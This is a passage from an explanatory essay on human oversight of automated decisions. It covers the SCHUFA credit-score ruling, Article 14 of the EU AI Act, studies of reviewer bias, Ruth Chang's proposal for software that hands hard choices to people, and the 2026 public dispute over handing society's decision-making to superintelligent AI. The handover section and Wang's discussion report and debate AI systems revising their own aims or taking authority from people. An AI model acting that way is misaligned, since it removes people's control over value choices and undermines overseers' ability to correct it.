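The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a version of this question in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which facts it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

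The ruling of 7 December 2023, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), rejected that last argument.

### Why the score was a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

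For the ban to cover SCHUFA, its score had to be a decision, software alone had to produce it, and it had to affect people significantly. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on people depended on how lenders used the score, and the Court relied on the German court's finding that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, producing it was already an automated decision.

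The Court also wanted to close a gap. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### A test for other arrangements

Strictly, the ruling covers only a score that one organisation sends to another. But its reasoning suggests that anyone who claims to leave judgement to people should be tested on how often the result depends on something other than the machine's output. If it almost never does, the machine is deciding, even if a person signs the letter. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only advice at another.

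An overall override rate can hide how rarely staff override low scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. Its staff approve 4 of the 200 and refuse 240 of the other 800 for reasons of their own. They have departed from the score in 244 cases, or 24 per cent, but only 2 per cent of applicants with low scores get a loan, so the score is decisive for that group. To find out whether its staff were deciding, the bank would have to count overrides separately for high and low scores.

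A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because a careful official will usually agree with an accurate machine. Having staff decide some cases before they see the score can help show whether they reach the same answers independently or merely defer to the machine.

Virginia's judges would easily pass the test, since they often overruled the risk score. But they treated Black defendants more harshly, which shows that a decision can count as human and still be bad.

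### What Article 14 requires

The Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers systems that only advise. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for recruitment and credit scoring, according to the law firm briefing Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do this must be able to:

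- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or Union law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

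This demands more than a signature, and laws rarely name a psychological bias. But Article 14 requires only that overseers are *able* to do these things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

### When it applies

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready. Legislators instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

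Systems installed before the rules take effect get more lenient treatment. If a bank installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Private firms therefore have a reason to install systems early and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

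The 2026 regulation also loosened organisations' duty to *ensure* that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They must now only take measures to support that understanding. Legislators wanted to spare firms, especially small ones, the cost of compliance. However, the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) separately requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

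### Green's criticism

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) makes the best-known case against relying on such duties. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

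Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. An organisation can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything, though the SCHUFA ruling has since made this harder in Europe. People with real discretion tend to accept a machine's mistakes and overrule its correct outputs. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

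Most of this evidence concerns verification, but some concerns judgement. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A score can therefore change how people weigh values without their noticing, even when they are free to ignore it. The effect has limits, since Virginia's judges were still lenient to young defendants with high scores.

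Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The people who bought the system had far more control over the risk of an incorrect match than the detective did.

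He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, but that if it sometimes does, it raises all the concerns that had made the court cautious.

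Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify it. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

### Do overseers correct bias or add it?

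The Commission's own researchers have run such a test. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some professionals worked alone, while others had advice from a "generic" program, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or from a "fair" one, which ignored both.

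The professionals followed the generic program as often as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at 55 per cent in an earlier summary. There were only two applicants to choose from, so someone who ignored the advice might agree with it about half the time. This was hardly blind trust, but the professionals were no more sceptical of the generic program than of the fair one. They also overrode the fair program in line with their own preferences, so it reduced bias by gender but not by nationality.

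These results may partly reflect a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. In the hiring task, the generic program was about 91 per cent accurate and the fair one about 85 per cent, though the researchers did not check this on separate data. A professional who wanted the best worker therefore had some reason to accept discriminatory advice. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A right to override does not settle how much accuracy they should give up for equal treatment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring results continuously and showing decision-makers data on their own biases.

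A study of real recruiting is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters contact people whose CVs suit a job. Software suggests 100 candidates for each job, and the recruiter can use or skip this list before searching the database. The table shows women's chance of selection relative to men's, with 1 meaning equal chances.

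| How candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who looked at the list came closest to parity, mainly because of the candidates they then found themselves. The ratio was 0.88 among those candidates and 0.79 among the candidates they took from the list.

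The study does not prove that the combination caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, and the software's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the jobs where they used it. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The recruiters may not have been weighing equality at all, because the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny led to fairer choices, which fits the finding that the gap was smaller among the people recruiters contacted than among the CVs they only saw.

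The professionals in the Commission's experiment could only choose between two applicants someone else had presented to them. Jobindex's recruiters could look for people outside the list, so they were doing the job as well as checking the machine. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this difference may matter for the design of oversight.

### A defence of the legal duty

A defender of Article 14 can accept most of this evidence. Under the article, oversight is a further protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by assigning a person to oversee it. Article 26 also offers an answer to the worry about scapegoats. If a bank gives an untrained clerk thirty seconds per file, the bank has failed in its duty, and the clerk's lack of training and time is evidence of that failure.

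Studies of average accuracy also cover only part of what an overseer is for. Suppose a faulty update makes benefits software reject everyone from one town. A clerk who can't improve on the software's ordinary predictions may still notice this, and needs the authority to stop it. Applicants also have an interest in putting their case to someone who can change the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

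This is a good defence of the duty, but it depends on enforcement. A regulator could require organisations to slip files with known errors into the overseers' work and count how many the overseers catch. For factual mistakes, that would answer much of Green's objection. Fairness is harder to test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer in hiring would have to apply European discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and not just the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, it is difficult to show that the machine has unduly influenced the overseer.

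### A queue that rejects nobody

Some designers are building limits on the machine into its software. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households should get humanitarian aid first when there is not enough for all. It ranks households and prepares a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". People set the weights, can veto a recommendation and can ask why a household ranks where it does. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover such a tool only when an organisation uses it for a public authority, but Nowak adopts the oversight duties regardless.

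The rule treats some errors as worse than others. If the software wrongly puts a family near the top, a reviewer can spend some time correcting it, but a wrongful rejection could leave a family without food. Software that already selects aid recipients makes many wrongful rejections. In Togo, a programme that used mobile phone data to find the poorest people missed 53 per cent of those it was meant to reach in rural areas.

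AllotNet is untested in practice. Nowak has trained it only on an artificial population with known preferences, to check that it could recover them. Nowak plans to train it next on how people in many cultures respond to 27 dilemmas about aid. Its seven ethical criteria will stay secret until August 2030 so that they do not influence participants. That makes sense for a study, but an aid agency that used the model before then could hardly give a family a full explanation of its decision.

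A queue can also reject people without an explicit refusal. Suppose 10,000 households apply, there is money for 3,000, and reviewers have time to read 4,000 files. If they start at the top and spend all the money, 6,000 households get nothing without anyone reading their files. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a low place in the queue is a decision because it leads to refusal in almost all cases. The agency could reduce this problem by setting aside some money and reviewers' time for files drawn at random from the bottom of the list. If reviewers often found families there who needed help more than those at the top, the agency would know that the ranking was wrong.

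## Ruth Chang's proposal: software that hands hard choices to people

Software such as AllotNet has to put a queue in order, so it ranks one household above another unless their scores are exactly equal. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options can't be ranked this way, however much anyone knows about them. She wants software to recognise these cases, stop and hand them to a person. In her view, a person's commitment can make one of the options the better one, and a machine can't do that for them. If she is right, the five-step argument gains a reason for the human role that doesn't depend on people being wiser than machines.

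### Options on a par

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang describes a choice as hard when each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. One of her examples is a choice between a career in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, and a career in law, which offers financial security. Someone who finds neither better might conclude that they are equally good. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they are not:

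1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
2. The law career with a slightly higher salary is better than the law career without it.
3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the philosophy career.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, the extra salary would have made law the better choice.
5. So neither career was better, and they were not equally good either.

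Two £20 notes are equal in value, so if someone offers a penny with one of them, everyone should take that one. The same isn't true of the careers. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and a person who would happily choose between the careers because of an extra £500 a year can reject it. Chang cites survey research suggesting that people do make such judgements.

She concludes that besides better, worse and equal there is a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither. They are very different in kind but similar in overall value. For example, two essays may both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its thoroughness. Such options are still comparable, because a large enough improvement to one would make it the better choice. A law career at ten times the salary, for instance, might well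 be better.

### Ignorance, vagueness and the coin toss

Chang argues that a choice can be hard even when the chooser has all the facts, in reply to the objection that the choice is hard only because nobody can foresee thirty years of a career. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie knows how each tastes to them at that moment. They may find neither tastier, then improve the pie with whipped cream and still not find it tastier than the sorbet, and no further information would help.

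This is persuasive about desserts but less so about careers, where people always lack some information and that could be what makes the choice hard. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2026) reports that most philosophers who work on the question think such choices would stay hard even with full information, though a minority disagree.

Vagueness is a more serious rival explanation. The philosopher John Broome imagines comparing Stonehenge with a series of churches, from the most impressive to the least. As Laitinen and Sahlgren explain in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Broome thinks that for some churches in the middle, it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive. On this view there is no fourth relation, and "more impressive" is just a vague term.

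Chang's answer turns on when it is acceptable to toss a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that nothing in the relation between the options rules out a coin toss in three kinds of case:

- Under *uncertainty*, the person is in effect choosing between two closed boxes.
- If the options are *incomparable*, no comparison between them holds at all, so reason can't favour either.
- If the difficulty is *vagueness*, the person may sharpen the word whichever way they like. Someone unsure whether a converted barn counts as a house can simply decide that it does.

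Chang thinks options on a par are different. They can be compared, and their differences matter, so a coin toss would be the wrong way to choose between two careers. There may still be an outside reason to toss a coin, such as a lack of time.

The claim about uncertainty is plausible only when nobody can find out more. A child-protection team that is unsure whether a child is in danger should look at the file again before tossing a coin. The claim about vagueness is doubtful for a different reason. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat disputes about the safety of AI systems as vague, but they hold that mathematics alone can't resolve them and that developers need to deliberate and hear from the people affected. Someone can therefore think that hard choices are vague and still refuse to toss a coin, which weakens Chang's argument against vagueness.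 The difference between vagueness and parity may not matter much to a software designer, since people have something to discuss in both cases. If the difficulty is uncertainty, however, the software should look for more evidence before it interrupts anyone.

### Committing and drifting

Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. Some reasons come from the facts, such as a lawyer's salary. When those are on a par, she argues, a person can create a new reason by *committing*, which means putting themselves behind some feature of an option. Someone who commits to intellectual excitement gains a reason to become a philosopher, and philosophy may now be the better choice for them. Someone else might commit to security and then have most reason to choose law. Committing works only within the limits that the other reasons set, so nobody can use it to create a good reason for murder.

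A person can also *drift*, for example by going to law school to please their parents. Chang considers this a rational response too, although the drifter stands for nothing in particular. It is hard to see why she allows a person to follow the path of least resistance but not a coin toss. Drifting matters for her design because an official with a long queue of hard choices is likely to drift through most of them.

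### Why a single score leaves no room for parity

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why parity is a problem for machine learning. To rank possible results, a learning system needs an *objective function*, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. One number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so the formula cannot represent parity, which is a fourth relation.

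A programmer can't get round this by giving options on a par the same score. Call the scores s(philosophy), s(law) and s(law+), where law+ is the better-paid version. Philosophy is on a par with both versions of law, so

s(philosophy) = s(law) and s(philosophy) = s(law+)

It follows that s(law) = s(law+), which is wrong, because the same career with more pay is better.

Another fix would be to treat any two scores within half a point of each other as a hard choice. The program would then correctly leave philosophy unranked against both versions of law. But it would also report a hard choice between law with the extra salary and law without it, even though that choice is easy. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that to learn parity, a system would need examples of how pairs of options compare as well as ratings of single options, which would make the training data hugely complex.

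Flagging the cases in which the software has low confidence, as systems like Jev do, won't reliably send people the value conflicts they are supposed to receive under the five-step argument. Wang points out that a system may have low confidence about which of two options to choose because it lacks information or because they are equally good. A system may also have all the relevant information about two job candidates and still face a hard choice between them.

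Goodman gives the example of an employer who wants a fair hiring program and has to pick a mathematical definition of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three plausible fairness conditions can't generally all hold at once. Goodman infers that some of the competing definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The proof shows that the employer must choose, but not that the definitions are on a par, since one might still be better for a particular job. Goodman concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve, while Chang sees the same gap as a reason to design AI differently.

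### The design

Chang presented her alternative in a February 2025 talk, which the doctoral student Michael Cheng summarised in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. She wants the software to take values as its inputs, whereas many current systems use measurable stand-ins. For example, a hiring program may look for CVs like those of existing staff when the employer wants someone who will do the job well. The program will then mark down good applicants who are different. Chang wants it to process evaluative facts instead, such as whether a candidate is reliable.

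Laitinen and Sahlgren give a separate reason for this, which is that value doesn't rise in proportion to measurable quantities. A first car may be very useful to its owner, but a tenth adds almost nothing. But somebody still has to supply the evaluations, and a manager who calls a candidate reliable may be as biased as the comparison of CVs.

Chang also wants many small systems, each for choices in which the same things matter. One system might cover hiring day nurses and night nurses, and another hiring a finance director, even if the same personnel office handles all three. This goes against the trend towards general-purpose models.

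Each system could report that one option is better, that the options are equal, or that the choice is hard. A person would then resolve a hard choice by committing to one of the options. Suppose a school needs a music teacher, and the program finds that a brilliant performer and a patient tutor of beginners are on a par. The hiring committee discusses the two candidates and decides that the school stands for patience. It appoints the tutor, and the program gives patience a little more weight in later rounds. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, similarly describes hiring committees whose answers shape both the outcome and the algorithm.

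Chang argues, in Cheng's summary, that the program should ask the committee even if it could predict the answer, because without an actual commitment the machine's values and the people's values drift apart. In the example, patience gains importance only because the committee commits to it, so a program that raised its weight based on a forecast would be acting on a value the school doesn't yet hold. This argument depends on Chang's theory that commitments create reasons. Someone who thinks the committee merely discovers what it already prefers will find an accurate prediction just as good as asking.

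The interviewer in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) raised another objection, that little seems lost if the software goes wrong only in hard choices, where either option is acceptable. Chang compared such software to parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. This is a good reply for decisions that shape a person's own life, but it has less force when a firm is choosing between two suppliers.

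### The Oxford project

The project to build such software is small. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists it among 20 projects that received seed grants of up to £200,000 for about a year's work. The projects were chosen from over 300 applications. Chang leads this one with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the team includes the logician Kit Fine and Google DeepMind's Sian Gooding.

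According to Oxford's Faculty of Law, the team uses simplified "toy" models. One strand of the work concerns recruitment, and in another the team is prototyping an app for personal decisions. The user enters a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks the user for a possible commitment. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes describes the aim as "decision-support AI", which is more modest than software that decides everything except the hard cases.

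The team does not appear to have published any test of whether its software finds the right cases, so the design remains a proposal. In February 2026 Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive but that alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values, is impossible without it. She also called her work a very small part of that effort.

### Wang's identification problem

Wang agrees that current AI agents miss hard choices, but argues that Chang and Goodman haven't said precisely which systems fail, or what harm results. Wang calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equal. This covers parity and possibly other cases. (Chang uses the same word for values that have no common unit of measurement, which she thinks people can often rank easily.)

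The *identification problem* is that an agent can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options where one is clearly preferred. Wang considers the two standard ways of pursuing several aims at once. The first, a weighted sum, ranks all options, so it can't represent options that have no ranking.

The second, *Pareto optimisation*, uses no weights. It discards any option that another beats on at least one aim and matches or beats on the rest, then keeps all the others. Suppose someone is looking for a flat:

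| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 10 minutes | Kept |
| B | £700 | 30 minutes | Kept |
| C | £950 | 35 minutes | Discarded, since A and B are both cheaper and nearer |
| D | £699 | 2 hours | Kept, since it is the cheapest |

Two flats can both remain on the list without the choice between them being hard. Hardly anyone would hesitate between B and D, and the list would also include two flats that the person considered exactly equal.

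Language models complicate this argument because they can readily generate text that calls a choice hard and explains why. Wang replies that a model advising on a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona is predicting text, not choosing between the cities, and has no aims of its own concerning architecture or cheap seafood. It might in principle learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but Wang doubts this is feasible, since the data rarely distinguish such choices from those where people are indifferent or uncertain.

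Chang's design needs software that can tell when people face a hard choice, whether or not the software finds the choice hard itself. This is the weakest part of the case, because experiments are needed to show whether a language model can do it, and none of the studies Wang reviews tested that.

Wang identifies three harms:

- *Blockage*: designers often want a system to respect several values that have no exact exchange rate. Even if every expert agreed that several sets of weights were acceptable, the system would apply one set and treat as settled a choice that the experts considered open.
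- *Untrustworthiness*: Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If the student had found this easy, people would have doubted his judgement, and they may similarly doubt a machine that never finds anything hard.
- *Unreliability*: developers train systems on records of what people chose. A record that someone went to Lisbon doesn't reveal whether they preferred it, picked it arbitrarily or came to prefer it by thinking it over.

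Blockage and unreliability are the more serious worries because they can make a system misrepresent what people value. The worry about trust rests on a feeling that people don't seem to have about all machines. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary computer programs take decisions without requiring them to recognise hard choices.

### A panel of formulas

Wang suggests running several scoring formulas together, each with slightly different but acceptable weights. If the same option scores highest on all of them, the system has a preference. If the top option varies, the system reports a hard choice. The table applies this to the two careers, with invented ratings out of ten. Philosophy gets 8 for excitement and 4 for security, while law gets 4 and 8. A small pay rise lifts law's security to 8.4, and a large one lifts it to 9.

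| Weight on excitement | Philosophy | Law | Law, small rise | Law, large rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.80 | 6.20 | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.20 | 6.50 |
| 55% | 6.20 | 5.80 | 5.98 | 6.25 |

The formulas rank philosophy and law differently, even after the small rise, as the small-improvement argument requires. After the large rise, they all rank law higher. They also all rank law with either rise above law without it, so this method avoids the mistake of the half-point margin.

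Wang hasn't tested this concept. It suggests that the identification problem, which affects a single optimiser, may not affect a system that combines several. Somebody must still decide which range of weights is acceptable. If the range ran only from 49 to 51 per cent, every formula would favour law after the small rise, and the choice wouldn't reach a person. Whoever sets the range therefore controls how many choices reach people, just as whoever sets Jev's confidence threshold does.

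The formulas also can't show why their results differ. An engineer who believed that one set of weights was correct, but didn't know which, could run the same software. Wang accepts that methods for handling such uncertainty could be adapted, but insists that the two problems are different, because more knowledge would resolve the engineer's uncertainty but not a hard choice.

### When nobody has time to answer

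Wang lists three ways a system could respond if it can detect a hard choice: pass the choice to a person, pick at random or resolve it by itself.

Chang favours software that hands hard choices to people. Wang objects that this can defeat the purpose of automation. A self-driving car continually balances safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and many of those trade-offs may be hard. Passing them all to the driver would be dangerous. Wang expects similar difficulties in automated trading, healthcare and military uses. Chang is nevertheless involved in an early-stage project on algorithms that would help senior commanders recognise hard choices, both in war games and in the field. This approach may suit a commander planning next month's operation better than one under fire.

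Frequent hard choices are a problem even without such time pressure. Chang's examples of potentially hard choices include hairstyles and toaster ovens, so difficulty alone isn't enough reason to interrupt someone. Suppose an employer's software makes 2,000 comparisons between candidates and a committee needs half an hour for each hard one. The committee needs 30 hours if 3 per cent are hard, but 200 hours if 20 per cent are, and in that case its members will probably drift. Unless they admit this, the program will treat their decisions as commitments and adjust its weights to match. Wang recommends concentrating on systems that choose neither very often nor very fast.

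A random pick is quick, easy and perhaps fair. Wang considers it fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but unfitting for Sartre's student. Chang would object to picking at random even for the holiday. But she allows outside reasons such as saving time, so the two might agree that a moving car may choose at random.

The third possibility faces what Wang calls the *resolution problem*. Resolving a hard choice, in this sense, means forming a preference where one had none, through deliberation and without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Some AI systems can modify their own reward formulas, but only within a framework that people designed and only to serve those people's purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion here and doesn't claim to prove that machines could never do more.

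It is also unclear whether anyone should want AI agents to resolve hard choices themselves. A system that could revise its aims would be harder to control and interpret, and people may want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves whatever machines can do. But picking at random weakens the link between an agent and its action. Wang argues that if people ever want to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, the agent must have resolved it. Wang calls this a big "if" and leaves the question open.

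A fourth possibility is for people to settle a hard choice in advance, as the lung committee tried to do with its weights. A city could decide how much time a bus should lose to give cyclists more room, and the software could apply that decision in a fraction of a second. This answers much of the objection about speed but doesn't get rid of hard choices. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a rule that ranks one option above another leaves open what to do when the second option improves a little. The city's rule may not settle what the bus should do when a passenger needs to reach a hospital.

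### Committing on behalf of others

Chang's theory is most convincing when people shape their own lives. Someone who commits to philosophy creates a reason for themselves, but it is much less clear that a judge who commits to giving more weight to a defendant's youth creates one for the victim, or for the judge in the next courtroom. Since each commitment also changes the algorithm, one made in an early case could affect how the software treats hundreds of later defendants who had no say in it.

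Laitinen and Sahlgren ask who could make the commitment for a robot. The robot can't, because it has no will. Its designers can program a preference, but this gives them power over the outcome without the authority to decide it, much as someone who builds a faulty voting machine can change an election result without the right to. The owner can commit on their own behalf, but a self-driving car also endangers pedestrians, who perhaps should have a say too. A delivery robot could stop and phone its owner about each hard choice, but then it would no longer be fully autonomous.

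A defender of Chang can reply that groups make commitments too. A hiring committee can decide what its firm stands for, and the Oxford project concentrates on recruitment. This reply is reasonable where the committee has the authority to speak for the firm. But the committee's authority comes from its position, and it would have that authority even if one candidate were plainly better. Parity could therefore explain why the software has no correct answer to find, but establishing who may decide for everyone affected requires a separate argument about authority.

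## The 2026 dispute over who should have the last word

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue in public about who may decide for everyone. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should give some of its decision-making power to *superintelligent* AI, meaning systems that far surpass people in intelligence. Critics call the full version of this idea *handover*, in which people entrust the direction of society to AI. Under handover, people would also give up the value trade-offs that the five-step argument leaves to them.

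### Reported views and stated views

Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. The article doesn't say how many employees think this, and it quotes none of them.

People can also expect handover without wanting it. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked a "silent consensus" in the industry, which he said people share because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expected a benevolent AI to rule permanently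 if all went well. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone might die.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that losing all agency, control and voice in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Neither executive named Anthropic.

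Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said several things that critics could use. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people, and described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding. But Mills reports that he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Mills also mentions an old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

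Amodei replied the day the article appeared, but Axios stood by its report. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern, but had a more mixed view of letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills's second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports his view that in many such cases more autonomy was clearly desirable and would "save a lot of lives".

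Readers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has said in public for years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The remark about life-critical cases fits the denial if it referred to tasks such as driving. The economy in which AI distributes resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is close to the centre of politics, but Amodei offered it as a possibility, not a plan. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address these earlier remarks.

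All the companies involved sell AI, and Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. The executives' public positions are close. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing over governance.

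### Where a task ends and governing begins

Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. A car that takes a passenger to hospital is completing a task, and a system that decides which towns will have a hospital is governing. Many cases in between are less clear. A language model at Meta that decides whether to remove one post is completing a task, but its decisions on millions of posts determine what people can say on Facebook about refugees or the police.

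One way to distinguish completing a task from governing is to ask whether people set the aim and can still change it once they see the results. By this test, the software that ranks lung patients is completing a task, because a committee and a board argued over its weights and can do so again. It would be governing if it chose the weights itself or if nobody could change them. A task can also turn into governing without any new decision, if the people who could change the aim stop looking at the results.

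Software is the awkward item on Amodei's list because writing a program from beginning to end is a task, but the program may be part of the next AI model. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each version speeds up the development of the next. Amodei accepts that limits may be needed here, and that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times points out that he did not say where the limit should be.

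People who favour more delegation often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less. This argument is persuasive because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but it gives little support to letting machines choose between conflicting values. That would need separate evidence that machines can make such choices well.

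### A machine that looks for common ground

The largest experiment on the question is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024). They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on small groups in Britain who were discussing subjects such as immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. It works in rounds:

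1. Each participant writes down an opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how far the participants would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose among the drafts.
4. Participants rank the statements they are shown and write critiques of the top one.
5. The language model revises the statement in the light of the critiques, and the participants judge it again.

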